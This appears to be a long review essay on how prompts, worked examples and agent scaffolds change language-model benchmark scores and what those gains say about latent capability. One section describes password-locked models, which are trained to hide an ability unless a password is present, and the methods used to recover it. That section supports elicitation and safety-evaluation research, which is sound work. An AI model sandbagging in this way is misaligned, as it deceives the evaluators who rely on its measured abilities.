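| New destination, repeated actions | 30.0% | 42.5% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 46.6% |
| Shortest solution | 20.1% | 39.5% | 50.0% | 53.3% | 43.3% |
| One of each of the six types | 32.0% | too long | 23.3% | 23.3% | 50.0% |
| One same, one different | 28.3% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 60.0% |
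| Both different | 1.6% | 5.2% | 0% | 3.3% | 6.6% |

When both examples came from another task type, every model's success rate fell below 7%. Claude went from completing more than half of the tasks to almost none, a drop too large for doubts about sample size to matter. One matching example was enough to prevent this drop in most models, even when the prompt also contained five examples of other types.

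Bhambri and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents retrieve and copy solutions instead of reasoning. Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The prompt doesn't list the valid commands, so the agent can learn them only from the examples. When the task was to heat something, the mismatched examples showed objects being put somewhere, and when the task was to put something somewhere, they showed objects being examined under a lamp. ALFWorld has separate commands for heating, cleaning, cooling and switching on a lamp, and in five of the six pairings the examples would normally lack a command the test task needs.

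GPT-3.5-Instruct did worse in two further tests even though the examples contained everything it needed, so missing commands can't be the whole explanation. Its success rate at placing two objects fell from 52% to 9% when the examples showed placing only one. Its success rate at placing one object fell from 18% to 0% when the examples showed heating an object and then placing it. Both results support the researchers' view that the agent was following the examples too literally.

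The synonym result is harder to use because the replacement introduced errors. In the printed prompt, the command "open" has become "oballpointpen", apparently because the program replaced "pen" wherever it occurred, and "potato" has become "saucepanato". An agent that copied the example would send the simulator a command it doesn't recognise, so GPT-3.5-Turbo's fall to 1.6% is weak evidence about the effect of synonyms. The losses of only a few points by Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct are more surprising.

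### Problems that grow harder than the examples

*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) tested whether a model can learn a procedure from worked examples and apply it to larger problems. The test used Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about rearranging blocks into stacks. The model writes the whole plan in one answer, so unlike an agent, it doesn't get the result of one move before choosing the next. The table covers 261 of the easiest problems, in which all the blocks start unstacked and the goal is a single stack.

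| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 19.1% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 21.0% | 10.3% | 5.0% |
| Reasoned example, general to planning problems | 15.3% | 4.6% | 6.9% |
| Reasoned examples, method for any Blocksworld problem | 37.1% | 37.1% | 51.3% |
| Reasoned examples, stacking from the table only | 40.6% | 24.5% | 59.3% |

Stechly and colleagues argue that chain-of-thought examples help only when they are extremely specific to the problem, but their results support a weaker claim. A general method that applies to any Blocksworld problem raised GPT-4 to 51.3%, close to the 59.3% it reached with the narrower stacking examples. With Claude, the general method beat the stacking examples by almost 13 points.

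Stechly and colleagues' result about size is stronger. The examples used stacks of two or three blocks, and the tests went up to 20. Accuracy dropped sharply as the stacks grew, whichever prompt the model had, although a stack of any height is built by repeatedly finding the next block in the list and putting it on top. Accuracy fell similarly on long arithmetic expressions, even though the models they checked got all 118 possible single steps right. They infer that the models hadn't learned the procedure. That is plausible, but a model can also lose its place in a long expression while doing each sum correctly.

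They also tried examples with incorrect reasoning. When GPT-4-Turbo had to join the last letters of a series of words, it scored 51.1% with correct examples, 48.2% with incorrect ones and 10% with the question alone, so $L$ is only 7%. However, it scored 52.5% with "Let's think step by step" and no examples, which suggests that writing out the steps raised the score and the examples didn't raise it further.

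A different type of example may work better for planning. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel et al., 2025) points out that ordinary chain-of-thought examples go straight to the answer, whereas planning often requires trying several paths and backtracking. It reports state-of-the-art results on planning benchmarks with an improved version of Algorithm-of-Thoughts, a prompting method that addresses this. The failures in Blocksworld may therefore be partly due to the type of example used.

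### Evidence from newer agents

GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are long superseded, and the ALFWorld runs date from April to September 2024. More recent studies address the same questions with different designs. Kim and colleagues changed what the agent thinks about, asking it to reflect on its current state in relation to its goal. Averaged over GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama 3.1 models, these thoughts were slightly longer than ReAct's, yet the agents attempted fewer invalid actions. This suggests that the content of the thoughts matters, although the experiment has no placebo.

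*Think Locally, Explain Globally* found that even newer agents often abandoned their stated plans, with o4-mini and Claude Opus 4.5 each doing so in more than half of cases. The study didn't alter the plans, so it can't show what the agents would have done with different plans or with none.

A model with built-in reasoning can plan privately and then write a stock phrase as its visible thought. If the placebo test were run on such a model today, an unchanged score would be weak evidence that the content of thoughts makes no difference.

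### Format and exploration as useful help

One reply to these experiments is that a prompt can be worth using even if it teaches the model nothing about reasoning, because a test may not measure a model's ability if the model answers in the wrong format. With the original ReAct prompt, every Claude 3 model scored 0% on ALFWorld. When Verma and colleagues added an instruction to give one action at a time and to start with the action, Opus scored 56.6%, which is probably a better measure of what it could do. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 1%, so testers may need to adjust the format instructions for each model.

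GPT-4o scored 0% with every prompt because it wrote explanations before its actions. Bhambri and colleagues chose not to write software to extract the actions because the other models had no such help, although Claude had received its own instruction. GPT-4o's score is better read as a failure to elicit answers in a usable format than as a measure of its planning ability.

An example can also show an agent how to explore. Examples with the shortest solution roughly doubled GPT-4's score, from 26.7% to 53.3% in the June version, while the other models did somewhat worse. Min and colleagues similarly argue that demonstrations in general may be the clearest way to tell a model which task to perform, even if it learned how to perform the task during training.

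The critics' best answer is that the examples may not help with tasks they don't match. Yao and colleagues could cover all of ALFWorld's task types with only 18 handwritten examples, but a general assistant will meet tasks that nobody has written a matching example for. The mismatch results suggest that these older agents would have done much worse on those tasks than their benchmark scores implied.

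## Whether a higher score shows an ability the model already had

A new prompt leaves a model's weights unchanged, but it can supply information the model lacked, so a higher score doesn't always show that the model already had the ability. It is fair to conclude that Claude 3 Opus could already do ALFWorld tasks, because it needed only an instruction about the form of its answers. Higher scores are weak evidence of existing ability for the TAU-bench agents whose prompts contained solutions to test tasks. Most prompts fall somewhere between these two cases.

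### Having an ability and showing it

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it responds well across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if it does so under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't provide the capability. Their example is translating single French words into English. A prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary isn't. A latent capability is then one that the model possesses but doesn't exhibit under the prompt in use.

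In symbols, let $S(M,x)$ be the average score of model $M$ with prompt $x$, and let $R$ be the set of reasonable prompts. The model's capability is the highest score that any of them can produce:

$$C_R(M) = \sup_{x \in R} S(M,x)$$

If a tester used prompt $x_0$, the latent part of the model's ability is $C_R(M) - S(M,x_0)$. It depends on what $R$ contains, so two testers with the same data can disagree about how much of a model's ability was latent.

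### Four ways a prompt can raise a score

- Removing an obstacle: the model could do the task but refused, used the wrong format or gave up early. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, also lists agents that wait for a human's approval and agents that describe how to do the task instead of doing it.
- Selecting a skill: the model learned the skill in training, and the prompt makes it more likely to use that skill here.
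- Supplying information: the prompt contains facts about the task, or steps that solved a similar one.
- Adding computation: the model writes more before it commits to an answer, or takes more steps.

Most prompts do more than one of these things, as three common examples show.

| Prompt | Obstacle | Skill | Information | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" | May stop the model from answering too soon | Favours worked solutions over bare answers | Almost none | More, unless the model already reasons |
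| Example of the required format, from an unrelated task | Prevents invalid commands | Shows roughly what kind of task this is | How the tools work | Little change |
| Solved task almost identical to the test task | Prevents invalid commands | Shows exactly which skill to use | Most of the solution | Often less, because the run is shorter |

If a prompt raises a score by removing an obstacle or selecting a skill, the gain is good evidence that the model already had the ability. A gain from added computation also reflects what the model can do, but only with a particular budget of tokens or steps. If the prompt adds information, it is doubtful that the gain shows an existing ability, because enough information leaves the model little to work out.

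Testers can partly separate the four by changing one at a time, such as by using worked examples from unrelated tasks or keeping the number of tokens constant. On AppWorld, examples that weren't matched to the task still gave most of the gain, so near-solutions in the examples probably explain only a small part of it.

### What written steps add to computation

Mathematical results support the idea that writing out steps adds computing power. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Operations within a layer run in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations can run in sequence, however long the input is.

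Theorists describe the limit using circuit classes. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates, if the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length $n$. Earlier proofs showed that transformers that answer at once can solve only problems in TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, studied how the limit changes when the model writes intermediate tokens first.

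| Tokens written before the answer | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log $n$ | At most slightly more, and only problems that need very little memory |
| In proportion to $n$ | Everything a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly more |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

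Their general result covers any number of tokens $t(n)$:

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The left side means that if a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in $t$ steps, some transformer can solve it with about $t$ written tokens. The right side means that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly $t^2 + n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each extra token therefore adds a limited amount of computation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a summary of the theory, reports that essentially all known results still place transformers without written steps inside TC⁰.

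*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains the extra power with a proof in which a transformer imitates a circuit, writing the output of one gate per token. Suppose the circuit flips the first input and then checks whether the result and the second input are both 1. With inputs 0 and 1, the model writes 1 for the flipped input, reads that token back, and writes 1 for the final answer. Because the model takes its own output as input, each token gets another pass through all the layers. With $T$ tokens, a transformer can imitate any circuit of $T$ gates. Without these intermediate tokens, a transformer whose numbers have fixed precision can't even tell whether a long string has an odd number of 1s.

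Li and colleagues also trained small transformers to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects, much like following five shuffled cups. Without written steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. Models that wrote out the intermediate arrangements learned the task. A third group learned to predict the same arrangements but couldn't write them down and read them back before answering, and these models did not solve the task well. The benefit therefore came from using the written steps, not just from the extra information in the training data.

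In this account, the content of the tokens matters because they must carry intermediate results. Li and colleagues use this to explain an experiment from the original chain-of-thought paper, in which a model that wrote only dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. The poor results with placebo thoughts on ALFWorld fit this explanation too.

However, the theorems show only that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them or that a model will use the extra tokens well when told to think step by step. Li and colleagues trained their models on correct steps from the start. The proofs also rely on idealised versions of the transformer, and some depend on unproven conjectures. The limits apply as inputs grow without bound, so a model with many layers may solve a short problem without intermediate steps even if it would fail on a long one.

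Agents also differ from the transformers in the theorems. Even an agent that writes no thoughts produces an action at each step and reads the result, and the environment stores much of what it has done. If the agent can run Python, it can use code for long calculations. The theory therefore gives less reason to expect written thoughts to help much in a 20-step task with good tools than in a single answer, and even less if the model has built-in reasoning.

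### Recognising a task or learning a new one

With worked examples, the question is whether the model recognises a task it already knows or learns one from the prompt. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) developed a theory of how recognition could work. In their account, each training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography", that shapes how the text continues, and the model has to infer that concept to predict the next word. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was", the model infers that the concept is probably nationality and answers "Polish".

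The model's prediction averages over all the concepts $\theta$ that it knows:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \theta, \text{prompt})\; p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})\, d\theta$$

After $n$ examples, the weight of a wrong concept $\theta$ relative to the right one $\theta^*$ is

$$\frac{p(\theta \mid \text{prompt})}{p(\theta^* \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\; e^{\,n\, r_n(\theta)}$$

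where $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example, which is negative if the examples fit the right concept better. If each example is half as likely under the wrong concept, ten examples reduce its relative weight by a factor of 1,024. But if the model gave the right concept no weight to begin with, no number of examples could select it. Xie and colleagues assume that the right concept is among those the model learned in training. Within this theory, then, a gain from examples always reflects something the model already knew, but that is an assumption and not a finding.

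The theory also helps explain why examples can hurt performance. A list of unrelated examples looks unlike ordinary text, and the proof requires each example to give more information about the concept than this mismatch takes away. In tests on a small artificial dataset, Xie and colleagues found settings in which models did better with no examples than with a few. It is uncertain whether large models work as the theory describes. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes work from the same year arguing that they don't, because their predictions break a rule that any Bayesian learner must follow when the order of the examples carries no information.

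Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, measured recognition and learning separately on 16 classification datasets. They isolated recognition by giving the examples random labels, as Min and colleagues had done, so the model could see the kind of task but couldn't learn the answers. They isolated learning by removing the instructions and replacing labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so the model had to work out from the examples what each label meant.

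Recognition hardly changed with the size of the model or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above chance with eight randomly labelled examples. Learning improved with larger models and more examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with arbitrary labels as with ordinary prompts and correct labels. Learning improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, later found that the two abilities compete during training, and that in-context learning was worse when they competed more strongly.

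These results make it unsafe to assume that examples only reveal existing skills, especially in large models. But learning a new skill is hard to separate from recognizing an old one. Pan and colleagues point out that a model might link the arbitrary symbols to concepts it already knows, which would be an advanced form of recognition. A trajectory also gives an agent much more to learn than a label. A comparable test for agents would replace every command with a meaningless word, then compare performance given a demonstration with performance given a plain list of the new commands and their meanings. A model that did well with only the demonstration must have learned the commands from it, since it could not have known them beforehand.

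### Abilities that researchers planted

With an ordinary model, nobody knows how much ability a prompt has failed to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by training models to hide a known ability. The models imitated a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The researchers used the password to measure what the models could do, then tried to recover that score without it.

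The main tasks were writing code, solving maths problems, explaining mistakes in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, and the weak model they imitated usually had 1 billion.

Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes the model's weights, worked very well when good demonstrations were available. On tasks that required a long answer, a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 did little better than training on four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Demonstrations from one subject also recovered hidden performance in other subjects, even when each subject had its own password. One solved problem can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the training must have mostly brought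 out abilities the model already had.

Demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, gave worse results. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often remained far below their score with the password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct attempts, needed no demonstrations and recovered most of the coding ability. It worked less well on maths, because the locked model imitated a 1-billion-parameter model that solved few problems, so there were few correct attempts to reward.

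Prompting is harder to judge from this study. Greenblatt and colleagues report that putting examples in the prompt sometimes wasn't enough on MMLU, but they had trained the locked model to answer badly even after a correct example. They made no special effort, though, to protect their models against clever prompts, and they consider the models poorly suited to testing prompting methods.

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) tested prompting more directly in *The Elicitation Game*. They used password-locked models and a more resistant type trained with circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal representations when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both types, but steering, which alters a model's internal activations while it runs, did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models,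 so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that those models could not write the code.

Natural abilities may be harder to recover than planted ones. Greenblatt and colleagues note that a locked model may follow a simple rule (if there is no password, do badly), whereas an ordinary model may fail for reasons that depend on the context in complicated ways. They also trained most of the models specifically to be good at the hidden task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. Small models that learned the lock from the start of training, rather than through later fine-tuning, took two to four times as much data to unlock.

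These results are even harder to extend to agents, because all of the tasks required a single answer and one change was enough to turn failure into success. An agent that fails at step 12 may have forgotten its goal, misread an error message and chosen the wrong tool, and a prompt that fixes one of these problems may leave the score at zero. Planted-ability experiments are good evidence that a model can score poorly on a task it has the skill to do, but they can't show how often that happens in agents or how much of the hidden skill a better prompt would recover.

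### How large the gains are

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for gains on different benchmarks. If a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a certain score with the help of a technique, and a model without it would need compute $C'$ to reach the same score, then the compute-equivalent gain is

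$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Davidson and colleagues looked for published cases in which a small model with a technique beat a larger one without it, and ran no experiments of their own. With a few examples in the prompt, a GPT-3 model with 6.7 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter version without examples on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the examples were worth at least a roughly 26-fold increase in training compute (175 / 6.7). On two other benchmarks, examples were worth only a doubling. Chain-of-thought prompting was worth about a ninefold increase on some maths and common-sense tests and less on others. The team found smaller gains for newer models, and notes that the largest model in the chain-of-thought comparison was undertrained for its size, which inflates the estimate.

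Most of the techniques in the survey helped more than a fivefold increase in compute would, and some helped more than a twentyfold increase would. The AI Security Institute gives a similar range for elicitation. Only two of the measured techniques were prompting methods.

The unit works poorly for agents. A bare language model can't browse a website at all, so no amount of training compute would let it match an agent that can. Even where a comparison is possible, the answer can be very unstable. On HotpotQA, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with an estimated ten times the training compute, and the LATS agent beat ReAct by 39 points. If the score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

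$$\text{CEG} = 10^{39/15} \approx 400$$

If the gap between the two models had been 20 points instead of 15, the same formula would have given about 90. Davidson and colleagues call the estimate very uncertain, since it rests on two data points.

Differences in points are easier to interpret, as long as it is clear what changed. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor. The model solved about 33% of the issues, compared with 62.2% in the best public scaffold known to use it. The better scaffolds often used more computation and had separate prompts for finding the bug, writing tests and trying again. The 29-point gap therefore reflects both added computation and information about the benchmark, and nobody has measured how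 much each contributed.

The size of such a gap also reflects how much work has gone into elicitation. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast success rates of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation on SWE-bench Verified, but 55% and 66% on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. They think the gap is narrower on Cybench mainly because far less work had gone into improving its scaffolds.

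Scores rose even more on InterCode-CTF, a set of security puzzles at high-school level. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, a 2024 Palisade Research report by Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, gives a score of 95%, compared with 29%, 40% and 72% in earlier reports. This comparison exaggerates the effect of the scaffold, because the 29% came from an older model, Gemini 1.0, and the 95% allowed five attempts per puzzle. Turtayev and colleagues also left out 15 of the 100 puzzles, mostly because those puzzles needed web pages that were no longer available. If those count as failures, the score is 81%, 9 points above the 72% that an earlier agent achieved on all 100.

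Their ablations suggest why the score rose. The full agent solved 81 puzzles. It solved 73 without a feature that forced the model to give its commands in a valid structure, 77 with 10 turns instead of 30, and 78 without a planning step. Removing a formatting obstacle thus seems to have mattered more than adding turns or a plan, though differences of a few puzzles could be chance. The model may also have seen some answers in training. When the researchers told an agent to submit answers without solving the puzzles, it got nine right. Seven of those took only one or two turns, which may just mean that the puzzles were easy.

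### Why a score is a lower bound

These gains are the basis for a common argument in safety testing. If a tester tries prompts $x_1, \dots, x_k$ from the permitted set $R$, then

$$\max_i S(M, x_i) \le C_R(M)$$

because someone may later find a better prompt. One success shows that a model can do something, but no number of failures shows that it can't. Davidson and colleagues conclude that developers should treat measurements of dangerous abilities as lower bounds and leave a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before a model reaches the level that would be dangerous. They cite a 2023 policy from Anthropic that counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and counted the warning threshold as met if it passed half of the tasks.

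The inequality applies to a model's true average score, but a measured score can be higher than that. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 50 tasks, and the agent's real success rate is 50% with each prompt. Each result has a standard error of 7 points, so if the runs are independent, the highest of the ten scores will be about 61% on average. Leaked solutions and faulty grading can also raise a score above what the model can do. A result is a safe lower bound only if the tester has ruled out these errors.

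A lower bound is also of limited use without some idea of how far below the ceiling it lies. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found that this gap was neither similar for all models nor smaller for better ones, so a fixed allowance wouldn't work. Across three scaffolds, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy on the harder of two sets of questions varied by 28 points, more than that of the weaker Claude models. The range was 14 points when runs that had crashed because of a software fault counted as failures. One scaffold also had different tools, so the variation isn't due only to prompts or planning.

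### What a prompt may contain

The lower-bound argument assumes that a model has a maximum score, which its measured score may fall below. If $R$ includes every possible prompt, it includes one that lists the answers to the test, and any model that can copy would score close to 100%. Most of the models that Ruoss and colleagues tested could replay a game they had just been shown. With no limit on the prompt, nearly every model would have nearly every ability, so calling an ability "latent" would mean very little.

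Under Greenblatt and colleagues' rule, a prompt must not provide the capability itself. This excludes the answer list and the dictionary, but it is less clear whether the rule excludes a page of French grammar or a demonstration that solves half of the task. Testers would have to judge each prompt separately, and they might disagree.

METR's guidelines draw the line by asking whether the same text could go into every prompt. Testers may add general facts that the model lacks, such as the date or how its tools work. If the model fails because it lacks a hint about one particular task, the failure counts as a real limitation. One way to formalise this is to fix the prompt before drawing the tasks $\tau$:

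$$C_R(M) = \sup_{x \in R}\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\,[\,s(M, x, \tau)\,]$$

where $s$ is the score on a single task. A prompt can't list the answers to tasks that its author hasn't seen, so the ceiling means something again. But the rule is weak for narrow benchmarks. ALFWorld has only six types of task, and a long enough prompt could include a worked example of each. It also doesn't settle what to do about agents that retrieve a different example for every task. Their library is fixed in advance, but the prompt isn't. The simplest solution is to count the library as part of the agent and say that the score belongs to the model and the library together.

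Another approach is to consider who might use the model. The AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments partly to judge what malicious users with different levels of skill, knowledge and computing power could achieve. Under this approach, a test allows only prompts that a given user could realistically write. A novice couldn't supply an expert's worked solution, so a score that depends on one is weak evidence of what a novice could do with the model. The drawback is that the same model then has a different capability for each type of user.

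The choice of rule matters most when the example is nearly identical to the test task. Suppose an AppWorld agent has to pay a bill, and its prompt contains the solution to another version of the same task. Under METR's rule, that example is a task-specific hint and shouldn't count towards the model's ability. But a company whose agent pays the same kind of bill every week will have last week's trajectory on file, so the score with the example is the one that predicts how its agent will do.

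## Controlled comparisons of model rankings under different prompts

A company choosing between two models mainly needs to know which one will do better, and a prompt can change both scores a lot without changing the answer. Suppose model A leads model B by $g$ points under one prompt, and a second prompt raises their scores by $\Delta_A$ and $\Delta_B$. A's lead is then $g + \Delta_A - \Delta_B$, so B overtakes A only if

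$$\Delta_B - \Delta_A > g$$

The numbers in this example are invented:

| Model | Short prompt | Reasoning prompt | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 68% | +8 |
| B | 52% | 71% | +19 |

B was 8 points behind and gained 11 points more than A, so the order reversed. If B had gained 15 points, almost twice A's gain, A would still have led by 68% to 67%. The order reverses only when the trailing model's gain exceeds the leader's by more than the original lead.

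Both leads also have to be larger than chance would produce, and two standard errors is a reasonable minimum for each. If models succeed about 70% of the time and the results are independent, a 5-point lead needs about 670 tasks per model to reach that minimum, far more than most agent experiments have.

### Three models and four strategies on TAU-bench

Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran the closest test of this question for agents. They tested three models with all four agent strategies that come with TAU-bench. Each combination attempted the same 15 retail tasks once, and Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customer throughout. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

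| Strategy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 11 (73.3%) | 10 (66.7%) | 10 (66.7%) |
| Few-shot | 11 (73.3%) | 8 (53.3%) | 9 (60.0%) |
| Act | 10 (66.7%) | 9 (60.0%) | 10 (66.7%) |
| ReAct | 8 (53.3%) | 7 (46.7%) | 6 (40.0%) |

ReAct is the act strategy with a written thought added before each action, so the difference between those two rows is the best estimate of the effect of written thoughts. Tool calling, the function-calling strategy from the original tests, differs from ReAct in both action format and error handling. If the model issues several commands at once, the tool-calling agent carries out only the first. A malformed command ends the task under tool calling, whereas ReAct lets the agent continue. Being able to continue should have helped ReAct, so it can't explain why ReAct came last. The few-shot strategy's airline examples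 contained test tasks, and although the results here are for retail tasks, Zhang and colleagues advise keeping the leak in mind when reading the few-shot row.

All three models scored lowest with ReAct. Each Claude model solved two fewer tasks with ReAct than with act, and GPT-4o solved four fewer. In the original TAU-bench experiments, ReAct scored higher than act on retail tasks. Sierra's repository doesn't provide a larger comparison because GPT-4o's retail scores with act and ReAct are blank.

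The evidence that ReAct is worse is suggestive at best. Zhang and colleagues compared each model's best strategy with its worst, ReAct, and none of the three differences was statistically significant. In total, 15 results favoured the best strategy and 5 favoured ReAct. If the results were independent, a split that uneven would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the models attempted the same tasks, so the results may not be independent, and the researchers chose which strategies to compare after seeing the scores, which makes an uneven split more likely.

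The evidence for a change in ranking is weaker still. Sonnet never ranked below another model, though GPT-4o tied with it under act. GPT-4o beat Haiku by one task with few-shot and act, lost to it by one task with ReAct, and tied with it under tool calling. When the researchers reran Sonnet with tool calling under the same setup, its score rose from 11 tasks to 13. A rerun can therefore change a score by more than the one-task margins between GPT-4o and Haiku.

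The scores in the grid are consistent with each strategy raising or lowering all three models' scores by the same amount. Predictions based on that assumption are within one task of the real scores in all 12 cells. Zhang and colleagues report that the choice of strategy accounts for 2.9% of the variance in results and the choice of model for 0.8%. By the same calculation, the interaction between the two, which is the only part that could reorder the models, accounts for about 0.4%.

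### A scaffold that hides the ranking

In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the scaffold removed the differences between models. In ComtradeBench, a test they built, an agent downloads trade records page by page, removes duplicates and subtotals, retries after errors and submits the cleaned data. The standard scaffold does nearly all of this with ordinary code. On one of the tasks, seven models, from Llama 3.3 70B to Claude Fable 5, submitted identical, fully correct data.

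The standard scaffold helped the weaker models most, so all seven models tied at 100%. When the models had to do the work themselves, Fable 5, Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 still scored 100%, but GPT-4o scored 40%, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama scored 0%.

GPT-4o's failures show how a small change in a prompt could affect models unequally. In 30 further runs, it always began by asking for page 0, although the pages are numbered from 1. It solved the task in the 14 runs where it tried another page number and failed in the 16 where it kept repeating the request. The error message marked the request as worth retrying, which may have contributed to the repetition. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but a sentence in the prompt explaining the page numbers might raise GPT-4o's score a lot and do nothing for the models that already succeed.

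### Three scaffolds on GAIA

Starace's experiment on GAIA is much larger, but it varied whole scaffolds. Five models attempted 53 questions at Level 1, the easiest of GAIA's three levels, and 86 at Level 2, with three attempts at each question. The three scaffolds were:

- ReAct, the usual single-agent loop.
- Planner-actor-rater, in which the same model plays three roles: one writes a short plan, one carries it out with tools, and one accepts the answer or sends it back.
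- Planner-then-executor, in which the model first writes a detailed plan without any tools and then follows it in a fresh prompt.

None of these conditions clearly excludes written reasoning. The default prompt in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, a documentation page for the software Starace used, includes an instruction to do some reasoning before acting. The experiment therefore compares ways of organising the work and can't show what a reasoning prompt adds.

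The table gives accuracy at Level 2, with 95% intervals in brackets. It leaves out runs that a software fault ended early.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% (68–84) | 77.9% (70–85) | 82.2% (74–89) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% (61–78) | 75.2% (67–83) | 86.0% (79–92) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% (48–64) | 83.7% (76–91) | 82.4% (74–90) |
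| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% (43–62) | 74.4% (65–83) | 71.0% (62–79) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% (24–39) | 50.7% (42–60) | 24.5% (18–32) |

Each scaffold has a different winner: GPT-5.5 with ReAct, Opus with planner-actor-rater, and Gemini with planner-then-executor. Sonnet is always fourth and Haiku always last.

Moving from ReAct to planner-actor-rater raised the three Claude models' scores by 19 to 28 points, Gemini's by 6 and GPT-5.5's by less than 2. Starace's statistical test, which allows for some questions being harder than others, rejects the hypothesis that the scaffolds affected all models equally (p < 0.0001). Starace had predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold. This held among the Claude models at Level 1, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but at Level 2 Opus had the largest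 gap of all five models.

The gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds overstates the effect of the scaffold, because the highest of three noisy scores is always above the lowest. For GPT-5.5 at Level 2, the interval around the 6-point gap excludes zero, but a gap between a maximum and a minimum can't be negative. The interval for a direct comparison of the two scaffolds includes zero, ranging from 1.6 points in favour of ReAct to 13.2 points against it.

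The difference in tools is a bigger problem. The ReAct agents had a full web browser, while the agents in the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's 28-point gap between ReAct and planner-actor-rater could therefore reflect the tools as much as the planning. Between the two scaffolds with the same tools, Opus's score differed by only 1.3 points. The effect of switching between those two still varied by model. Planner-then-executor scored 11 points higher than planner-actor-rater with Gemini and 26 points lower with Haiku. Haiku was already last, so its lower score didn't change any ranks.

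Built-in reasoning may also have differed between models. Starace set no reasoning option and treats reasoning as off for all five models, but *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* found that Gemini 3.1 Pro's can't be turned off. If Gemini was reasoning privately and the Claude models weren't, that would affect the ranking under every scaffold. It might also help explain why an added planner and rater helped the Claude models more, since they would have had no other opportunity to plan before acting.

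The software fault affected only Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. Leaving out the failed runs could inflate those models' scores if the fault was more common on hard questions, while counting them as wrong lowers the scores for a problem the models didn't cause. With the failed runs counted as wrong, Opus drops to 69.8% with planner-actor-rater and 65.5% with planner-then-executor, and ranks third under every scaffold. GPT-5.5 then leads with the first two scaffolds and Gemini with the third.

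The fault can also make two models' ranking appear to reverse when it may not have. At Level 1 with planner-then-executor, the fault ended 25 of Opus's runs and 13 of Sonnet's. Opus led by 83.6% to 79.5% when those runs were left out, but counting them as wrong put Sonnet ahead by 73.0% to 70.4%.

### Changing the code instead of the prompt

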